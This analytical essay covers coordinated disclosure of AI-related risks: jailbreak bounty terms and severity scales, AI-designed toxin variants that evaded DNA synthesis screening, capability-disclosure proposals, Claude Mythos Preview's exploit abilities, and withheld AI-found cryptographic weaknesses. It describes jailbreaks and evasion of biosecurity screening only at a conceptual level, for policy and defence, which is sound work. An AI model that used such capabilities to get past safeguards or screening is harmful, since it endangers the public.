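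It may also give finders who want quick action a reason to publish, much as finders had in the 1990s. Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity level, so a confidential report could wait behind a similar jailbreak that somebody posted online. *Redeploying Fable 5* promises immediate countermeasures only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and sets no deadlines for less severe classes.

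Scoring a technique zero because it is confidential also assumes that nobody else will find it. The draft allows for this by giving the maximum score to any technique so easy to find that "it might as well be public", but someone has to judge how easy that is. Caution seems warranted, since the 2017 software figures include flaws that outsiders independently found within weeks.

### A programme without secrecy terms

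When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Finders may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

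These terms are much closer to ordinary vulnerability disclosure than its biological bounty's terms, which bind finders to secrecy. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who compared the two in AI Frontiers, thought the difference reflected outside pressure more than the size of the danger, because the government had just shut down a model over a cyber jailbreak. The timing fits that explanation, but a working biological jailbreak may also stay dangerous for longer than a way to find software flaws that defenders can then patch, which is some reason to treat them differently.

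The HackerOne programme pays nothing for reports. This is an odd choice for the model whose abilities Anthropic most wants to control, because Anthropic had written that the lack of well-paid channels might tempt a malicious finder to sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it. Unpaid reporting may still suit professional researchers, who can build a reputation from work they are allowed to publish.

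### Who does the grading

The developer still decides how serious a report is, as it does in the jailbreak bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who objected to that arrangement, welcomed a shared scale. Resilient Cyber was more worried about who owns the scale, arguing that one maintained by the companies it grades will have trouble winning trust. It suggested moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The writer is a founding member of that rival project, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his point about trust holds regardless of who maintains the scale.

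He also described how US government agencies for years used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to patch, although the scores took no account of whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected machine. CISA has since told agencies to use a method that considers such circumstances. A jailbreak scale could repeat the mistake. The same technique is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a serious threat in a model that can change a company's live systems, and the four axes do not distinguish between the two.

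Other developers have helped to draft the CJS scale, but none is known to grade its own reports with it. The closest step to wider adoption came in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style rating that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three CJS axes. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If they all used its rating, a finder could expect similar treatment from each of them, though each company would still be rating jailbreaks of its own models.

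## Dangerous capabilities and biological design findings, 2022–2026

Anthropic's severity scale rates a jailbreak partly by what it lets an attacker do with the model. Sometimes a researcher discovers such a capability without bypassing any safeguard or finding any fault in the product.

An early case began in 2021, when the organisers of an arms-control conference invited a drug-discovery company to speak. Such invitations often lead speakers to think about how someone might misuse their work, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a report on the conference. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company took a model that designed medicines and avoided toxic molecules, and changed it to favour toxic ones. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be even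 more toxic, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in drug design.

Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational detail. They made none of the molecules, so they showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not whether its suggestions would work. Withholding the details probably did little to stop a specialist, because the central idea can be stated in a sentence and the training data was public. It did keep a list of candidates from people who could not have produced one, much as a finder might describe a software flaw without releasing an exploit.

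The researchers could not have reported the problem to a vendor and waited for a patch, because they were the vendor, and changing their own model would not have stopped anyone else from building another. Chemical suppliers and governments could do more to reduce the danger by watching who buys the ingredients, which they could do without seeing the molecules.

### Who can defend against a capability

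The maker of a flawed program can usually fix it, but the developer of a capable AI model often cannot protect the people the model endangers. If a model becomes good at breaking into computers, for example, a hospital has to rely on its software suppliers for patches and on its own staff to install them.

The developer can restrict its model, but the same ability may help those suppliers find their mistakes, and another developer may soon release a model with the same ability. Defending against a capability may therefore take thousands of separate patches, or a new check at every company that makes DNA to order. Shevlane and Dafoe worried in 2020 about misuse of AI that had no easy fix, but in one biological case researchers found something close to one.

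### The Paraphrase Project

Biologists who want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Many of these companies use screening software to compare each order with known toxins and viruses. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, asked whether AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it but the protein might still work. They compared this to paraphrasing a sentence.

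Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin and approached the leaders of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The companies' screening missed the rewritten versions, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Horvitz and Wittmann then showed their results to a few trusted contacts, some in government. A White House biosecurity official advised Horvitz against distributing the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Another called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

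Microsoft called the comparison to a zero-day imperfect because nobody was attacking. But a zero-day is a flaw the vendor doesn't know about, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and the makers of the screening software had not known about this one. The design tools were working as intended and exposed a flaw in someone else's product. Horvitz took advice from Microsoft's security staff and set up a response team modelled on those that handle software flaws.

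| Date | What the team did |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wrote its first internal report, dated the 27th, and began telling suppliers |
| Within about two weeks | Saw the first patches reach the major screening systems |
| Until mid-2024 | Tested and improved the patches in confidence |
| About July 2024 | Told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group |
| December 2024 | Released a preprint without the most sensitive details |
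| 2 October 2025 | Published in *Science*, with some data under managed access |
| July 2026 | Published a harder test of the patched software |

The first patches dealt with ricin, but software that catches one rewritten toxin may miss another. So the team widened the test to 72 harmful proteins and about 76,000 designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Before the patches, results varied widely between screening tools, and some flagged almost none of the most worrying designs. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched tools flagged an average of 97% of the designs that seemed more likely to work.

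Flagging 97% of designs is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks would be prevented. The team used computer predictions to judge which designs might work and made none of the proteins. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the patched software. The original danger may therefore have been smaller than the first results implied.

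The remaining 3% is also less useful to an attacker than a similar gap in a software filter. Swire had pointed out that someone can probe a program many times at little risk, but a DNA order goes to a company that may also check who the customer is, and a flagged order can prompt questions. If the software's misses were independent, a customer who ordered two of these designs would have a 99.9% chance of triggering at least one flag. Such customers seem to be very rare. James Diggans of Twist told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins.

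### Two weeks to patch, nearly two years to publish

Wittmann said in a Microsoft podcast that the major screening systems had patches within a week or two, and that the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish. Those were the first patches, and the wider testing took ten months. The team published more than a year after telling the industry.

A software embargo normally ends soon after the patch is released, because most of what the finder knows loses its value to attackers as users install the patch. The Paraphrase data could stay dangerous for longer, because someone might use it to study what the screening still missed or to attack a company that had not updated its screening. Some experts advised the team never to share such information, while others thought nobody could build defences without it.

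The team first submitted a paper that left out sensitive details, and *Science* rejected it as too vague for others to reproduce, according to The Tech. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit where team member Tessa Alexanian works, agreed to hold the withheld data and code and decide who could see them. The team sorted the material into tiers by how much it would help someone planning harm, and released anything that seemed to add little to what was already public.

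Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out how access works. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose to an expert committee, and those it approves sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms. IBBIS can release material to everyone once the danger has passed. Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and another organisation is meant to take over if IBBIS closes. Alexanian said rejected applicants would receive the reasons and could challenge them.

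Unlike the secrecy terms of the jailbreak bounties, these terms let anyone read about the flaw, its severity and how well the patches worked. Only people who want the hazardous material have to promise secrecy. Alexanian said that researchers had found the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data. Kaminsky met skepticism in 2008 when he asked network operators to trust a warning he would not explain.

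Managed access has drawbacks too. A committee can favour well-known institutions over an unknown researcher with a good idea, and one approved user can leak what everybody else has protected. Managed access also comes too late for the open-source design tools that the team used. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal from NTI, a security non-profit, to apply tiers to biological AI tools themselves. That could work for new tools that a developer keeps on its own servers, but not for those that people have already downloaded.

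*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four patched tools against a more determined attempt at evasion. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But all four depend on some resemblance to known threats, and Wittmann and colleagues expect them to become less effective as design tools improve. Software that could predict what an unfamiliar protein does would be a more lasting remedy, but none is ready for use. Diggans wants someone to repeat the Paraphrase study every six months because the design tools it used were already two years old when the *Science* paper appeared.

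### Suppliers that do not screen

The consortium that received the warning has more than 40 members in ten countries, but companies outside it also sell DNA, and a patch to screening software has no effect at a supplier that does not screen. Researchers and technologists have called on US lawmakers to make screening compulsory, in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

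The case for compulsion is stronger for DNA screening than for most software patches. A company that leaves its web server unpatched puts itself and its customers at risk, so it has some motive to act. A DNA supplier that skips screening saves money, while the risk falls on people who have never dealt with it. In the economic model of disclosure deadlines, such a supplier corresponds to a vendor that bears almost none of its users' losses, so publicity would do little to hurry it.

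Publicly naming DNA suppliers that do not screen could even do harm. Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, and argues that partial coverage can still work well if outsiders cannot tell which suppliers screen. A public list of unpatched products helps software users protect themselves, but a list of suppliers without screening would mostly help customers who want to avoid it. A coordinator would do better to contact those suppliers privately, and a regulator could require them to screen.

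### A coordinator for capabilities

Horvitz's team had to work out for itself whom to tell. In June 2024, while it was still working in confidence, Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a permanent system for such discoveries in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is one that could cause serious harm but may also help prevent it, such as skill at finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The proposal drew on interviews with 66 experts and borrowed loosely from CVD. It has three main roles:

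1. **Finders** report what a model can do. They may work for the developer, for a testing company or for a government, or they may be independent researchers.
2. **A coordinator**, preferably an office of the US government, receives the reports, judges which ones matter and sends them to the right people.
3. **Defenders** check the finding and act on it. An agency with the relevant expertise would lead a working group for each kind of risk, which could include AI developers, cloud companies and DNA suppliers.

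O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. They expected most reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models.

One of their hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the Paraphrase Project. Outside researchers test a biological design tool and find that it could help someone get dangerous sequences past DNA screening. They tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. If the developer does not, the researchers can do so themselves. Government laboratories then check the finding, and agencies work with DNA synthesis companies to improve screening. In the Paraphrase Project, Horvitz's team managed much of this through personal contacts. A researcher at a small university would probably have found it harder to reach the chief executive of Twist and officials at the White House.

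The system would work only while would-be attackers do not know about the capability or cannot access a model that has it. Secrecy therefore matters more than in ordinary CVD, and deadlines serve a different purpose. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to report within a time limit, and cited a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. Such a limit pushes the developer to report but does not push the agency that receives the report to act. Project Zero's 90-day deadline, by contrast, puts pressure on the party that has to make the repair.

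It is also unclear when the disclosure period should start. A finder can usually show that a software flaw exists by exploiting it, but a model's skill at chemistry or hacking tends to grow gradually. Many of the experts thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Some warned that a system built to respond to sudden jumps in capability could miss a series of small gains that add up to the same danger.

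Developers also have reasons to stay quiet. They fear that the government will leak their secrets or respond with new regulation. Someone who tests whether a model can work out nuclear secrets might also break the law by receiving them. The proposal called for legal protection for companies and whistleblowers, and for Congress to strengthen a reporting duty that President Biden had created by executive order in 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse that opened in 2026, handles software flaws, but no equivalent office collects reports of what models can do.

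### What developers share, and what they must report

AI companies have built their own private disclosure channel. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks (*FMF Information Sharing*). A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information and that the Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership.

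The update's examples of what members exchanged include collections of jailbreaks but no particular capability. Confidentiality could explain that, but so could commercial rivalry. A developer neither gains nor loses much by telling competitors about a jailbreak it has already fixed, but if it tells them that its next model can do something new, they can try to match it. Even full sharing within the Forum would leave out hospitals and DNA suppliers, which would have to do much of the defending.

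Developers can also voluntarily brief a government about a new capability. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished these briefings from incident reports, which are formal notices to an authority after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require them from January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, has similar terms.

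| Rule | What triggers an incident report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar events | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm linked to a model, including major cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

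None of these rules treats the discovery of a capability as an incident. California's clause on deception comes closest because it can apply before anyone is hurt, but it concerns how a model behaves towards its developer. A company that found its model could design a pathogen would not have to file an incident report if nobody had yet misused the model.

Officials may learn of the capability by slower routes. Large developers in California normally send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their own models. Companies that sign the EU code give regulators a report on a model's capabilities and risks by the time they put it on the market. A California developer that discovers a capability just after sending a summary could take almost three months to report it in the next one. That delay may be harmless for a slow trend, but it would use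 up much of the time that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to give defenders.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

In O'Brien and colleagues' other hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers during training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer tells the government, and agencies use the model to repair critical systems. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

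Anthropic faced much the same situation in 2026, but it made the main decisions itself. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to secure important software first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, called this "differential access". Anthropic was both the finder and the developer, and it also chose the defenders. It had promised rules for the individual bugs the model found, but there was no agreed rule for when to end the restriction on the model itself. No single repair marks that point for a general hacking skill, as a patch can for a software embargo.

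The length of the head start depends on the rival and the skill being compared. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, nine weeks after the announcement. By then sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI still judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits.

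Almost seven months after the announcement, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. That is much longer than Project Zero's 90 days, though still a short time to repair much of the world's software. Anthropic's count understates the benefit because it leaves out what Glasswing's members repaired in their own products. Even so, it suggests that having more people to write and install patches would have helped more than a longer head start.

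The announcement also revealed to rivals and foreign governments that such a model was possible. In the terms of the 2024 proposal, Anthropic gave up on keeping the capability secret and relied on denying outsiders access to it. Competitors probably learned little they could not have guessed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute had tracked AI hacking skills since 2023 and that they were already improving rapidly. Knowing that a model can write exploits is also not enough to train one.

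If Anthropic had said nothing, someone in the about 50 organisations in Glasswing might well have leaked the secret. Everyone outside the programme would also have missed the warning to patch faster. But the announcement advertised Anthropic's product, and few outsiders could check its claims. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that the company was praising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

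The AI Security Institute's tests partly address that complaint. The institute had access to the model and found it a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. In a June review, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Glasswing's members reported many more flaws, but spending on the search had also surged, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the better model.

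If Epoch AI is right, the case for restricting the model rests mainly on its ability to write exploits. That ability is more useful to attackers than to defenders, who can often repair a flaw without an exploit. The restriction may therefore have hindered excluded defenders less than it seemed to, since they could still search for flaws with other models. But a working exploit can also help a vendor decide which flaw to repair first, as PHP's developers found with PHP2Shell.

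## Withheld weaknesses in cryptography, July–December 2026

Most of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found were correctable coding mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the model could also find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, which can exist even when the code has no errors. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both found such weaknesses in encryption that people use every day, and neither company would say how its attack worked.

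### HAWK and a shortened AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, one of them on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST, the US standards institute, was considering HAWK among several schemes meant to resist quantum computers, future machines that could break most signature schemes now in use. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in its mathematics in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but not that anyone could find it.

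The attack reduced the number of steps needed to break HAWK's smallest key size from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, 2^64 steps would take 585 years and 2^38 less than five minutes. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

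The other attack was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The full version that Mythos Preview studied scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice.

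Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published its papers on HAWK and seven-round AES in full, with working code for the HAWK attack, and posted a notice to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. Nobody's messages depended on HAWK or seven-round AES, so full publication put no users at risk. Publication also let NIST reconsider HAWK before anyone adopted it.

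The delay was useful for checking the results. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is too slow to run, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that a method Mythos Preview had found in a week was correct. Anthropic held back the details of several other attacks on shortened ciphers until it understood them better. It also asked how researchers should respond if a model broke encryption that people were using, a question it would need answered within months. It said that academia, government and industry would all have to help answer it.

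### The lattice papers

NIST has chosen two main replacements for the cryptography that a quantum computer would break. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on it being very hard to find the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

On 16 November Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers a collection of results about lattices, including a new quantum attack. The US government also saw the work before publication, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026). Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. The cryptographers, calling themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their own assessment the same day.

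According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack mainly showed that resistance to a quantum computer would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if designers enlarged the individual components of these schemes. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the size of each component at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. Against these standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than attacks already known. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions, and no existing quantum computer could perform a tiny fraction of that number.

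CIRG advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. But it expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and wanted NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also wrote that the results did not break lattice cryptography.

Publishing in full was a harder choice than it had been for HAWK, because people already use ML-KEM and others might build on the attack. It still seems right, because the attack was too impractical for criminals to use and cryptographers needed the details to judge whether the standards would remain secure.

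The two weeks of secrecy went less smoothly. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, traced how the rumours spread. On 26 November *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic post on X then directed people to CIRG's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Because CIRG was an emergency panel, many readers assumed there was an emergency. Linux developers had similarly given away the secret of Meltdown by rushing in a patch, but this time outsiders guessed at something far worse than the truth.

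Knodel advised waiting for the disclosure and relying on independent cryptographers and standards bodies instead of "breathless commentary". That was good advice for the lattice papers, because anyone who ignored the *Nature* story for four days could then read the papers alongside an expert assessment. It is harder to follow when no one has promised an explanation, as was the case two days later.

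### The weaknesses in encryption now in use

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, it added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

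None of them named the affected systems. In a 3 December statement that also named no algorithm, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

Outsiders immediately began to work out what had been withheld. Within hours, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the notice with the agency's usual advice and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects a large share of web traffic and most cryptocurrencies. The private key is a secret number, and the public key is the result of adding a point on a curve to itself that many times. Computing the public key is fast, but recovering the private key from it on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps with the best publicly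 known method.

Valsorda's inference was plausible but not conclusive. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several widely used methods and suggested that RSA, an older system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, might serve as a stopgap with 3,072-bit keys. That would make sense if the new attack worked on smaller elliptic curves but not on RSA. But Matishak and Martin pointed out that the guidance did not describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems.

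Other hints followed. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that his company had received a briefing and could not share the details. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, in a post that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reprinted. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one widely used 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. An invented attacker who can carry out a billion billion steps a second shows how much that difference matters:

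| Steps needed to break a key | Time this attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 2^128, the cost of the best public method | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | Two weeks |

A cryptographer would call the curve broken in either of the last two rows, but this attacker could read messages only in the last. Officials can therefore be right that there is no immediate threat even when a curve is broken.

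Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

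Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave some independent support. Its technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

By early December, Anthropic had therefore made three quite different choices, the last of them jointly with OpenAI:

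| | HAWK and seven-round AES | Lattice papers | Weaknesses in current encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did users depend on it?** | No | Yes, but the attack was impractical | Yes |
| **Who heard early** | HAWK's designers, the US government, industry partners | Outside cryptographers, the US government | The US government, then Britain's NCSC and some companies |
| **Secrecy** | From June to 28 July | From 16 to 30 November | No announced end |
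| **What became public** | The full attacks | The full papers and an outside assessment | That weaknesses exist |

Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because a working description could help an attacker for years and help very few defenders. The case for withholding the dates is weaker. The dates might reveal something about how quickly an unreleased model can find such an attack, but without them outsiders cannot check that the companies reported "promptly". *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic made its discovery in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the labs and the administration had been talking since the summer. Both accounts may be right if the talks began with earlier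 and weaker results.

### Why the remedy takes years

Programmers can't fix a weakness in the mathematical problem behind an algorithm the way they can add the missing length check to OpenSSL. Longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA keys, may keep the algorithm secure for a while, but a better attack can then break those too. The lasting remedy is to replace the algorithm with one that relies on a different problem. Anthropic and OpenAI said that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses they found.

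Replacing an algorithm is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new one. A bank that drops elliptic curves cuts off every customer whose phone supports nothing else, so most organisations have to run old and new methods side by side for a time. They first have to find where they use the old algorithm, which may be in a payment terminal or a program that nobody has changed for a decade. The new methods also need more space, which matters in devices with little memory. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

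To block fake software updates, many devices check each update's signature with a method built into the hardware. If that method becomes weak, the owner may be unable to replace it with an update. The NSA warned that such devices might need costly hardware replacement, and urged buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Google's target is 2029, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and new purchases for US national security systems must meet the post-quantum rules from 1 January 2027. In June, Vought sent US agencies instructions for a faster migration in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Matishak and Martin reported that the most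 important federal systems have until 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures, and that everything else has until 2035, but Otto gave a single federal deadline of 2030.

Even a completed migration does not protect old messages, whereas a software patch protects whatever an intruder has not yet taken. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once an attack becomes practical, and the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting such traffic. If a hospital finishes migrating in 2030 and must keep its patients' records secret for 20 years, the records it sends in 2029 under the old method must withstand every attack discovered before 2049.

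This makes the usual embargo very hard to apply. An embargo that lasted until most users were safe would run for years, and a 90-day deadline would expire while almost everyone was still at risk.

### What filled the silence

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing". Neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, so people online feared that RSA had collapsed, or that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Cook's *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026) noted on 5 December that the rumours had gone from vague to specific within days. Constantin's *Prince* (2026) reported that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low as speculation about them spread. The price may have fallen for other reasons as well.

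In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) blamed official silence for the panic. He wrote that the experts who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to information if they spoke, so the public had to rely on "breadcrumbs". He feared that panic would lead to a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices and called the migration a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

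Soghoian's complaint is strongest when applied to the names of the algorithms. Knowing that elliptic curves are weak would help a network operator decide which systems to move first, while an attacker would still have to discover why they are weak. Elliptic curves would be an obvious target for any capable codebreaker in any case. By 3 December, versions of the supposed secret were also all over the Internet, ranging from careful inference to fantasy. Confirming or denying Valsorda's guess would probably have calmed more people than it would have helped to mount an attack. The counterargument is that official confirmation would give every rival laboratory better evidence than a rumour does that a large search was worth paying for.

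### Whether to stop looking

On 3 December the New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal added that the request came before the online rumours (*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every lab had agreed. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

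int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen reportedly feared a breakthrough that could "melt the internet". It is not known whether the NSA prompted the instruction.

The case for a pause is reasonable. Nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed, and VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the labs' work. Once a lab has shown that an algorithm is weak enough to replace, further improvements to the attack add little to the argument for replacing it but would make a theft more damaging.

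*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported "responsible disclosure", particularly where defenders need time to prepare, but opposed slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because others have tried hard to break it and failed. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, also thought it unsafe to assume that discoveries would stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but that gives her no obvious reason to welcome attacks on encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

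Her point about trust matters especially for the replacement algorithms. Valsorda found the lattice papers reassuring because they suggested that the labs had seriously attacked ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found no practical attack. CIRG wanted labs to also report which systems had resisted attack, what they had tried and how much effort they had spent. Software companies seldom publish reports of looking for bugs and finding none, but here such reports would help everyone choose what to migrate to. A pause on improving attacks against algorithms already being replaced is therefore much easier to defend than a pause on all cryptography research, but Chen's instruction reportedly covered lattice problems too.

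The NSA is also an awkward choice of supervisor, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asked whether it had already known of these weaknesses and kept quiet. He offered no evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified files could answer. He doubted that the US equities process, through which the government decides whether to tell vendors about flaws it finds, covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

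### The third finder

Two companies found these weaknesses separately, apparently within about a month of each other. VandeHei named Google as a third lab that had told the government of faster progress than expected, though "to a lesser extent". The rediscovery rates that researchers measured for software flaws in 2017 are of little use here, because rediscovery depends mainly on how many groups have a strong enough model and choose to use it on the problem.

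Suppose five other groups could make the attempt, and each has an independent 20% chance of success in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Within three years, which is still before most federal deadlines, it is about 96%. These numbers are invented. They could be too high if only the two leading labs have good enough models, or too low because models improve every few months and everyone now knows there is something to find.

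The two discoveries may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because the joint statement does not say whether OpenAI knew of Anthropic's result when it began looking, and the phrase "largely reproduced" does not settle the question. If OpenAI did know, its success shows how easily a lab can follow a hint. That is a different worry but hardly a smaller one, since everyone now has a hint.

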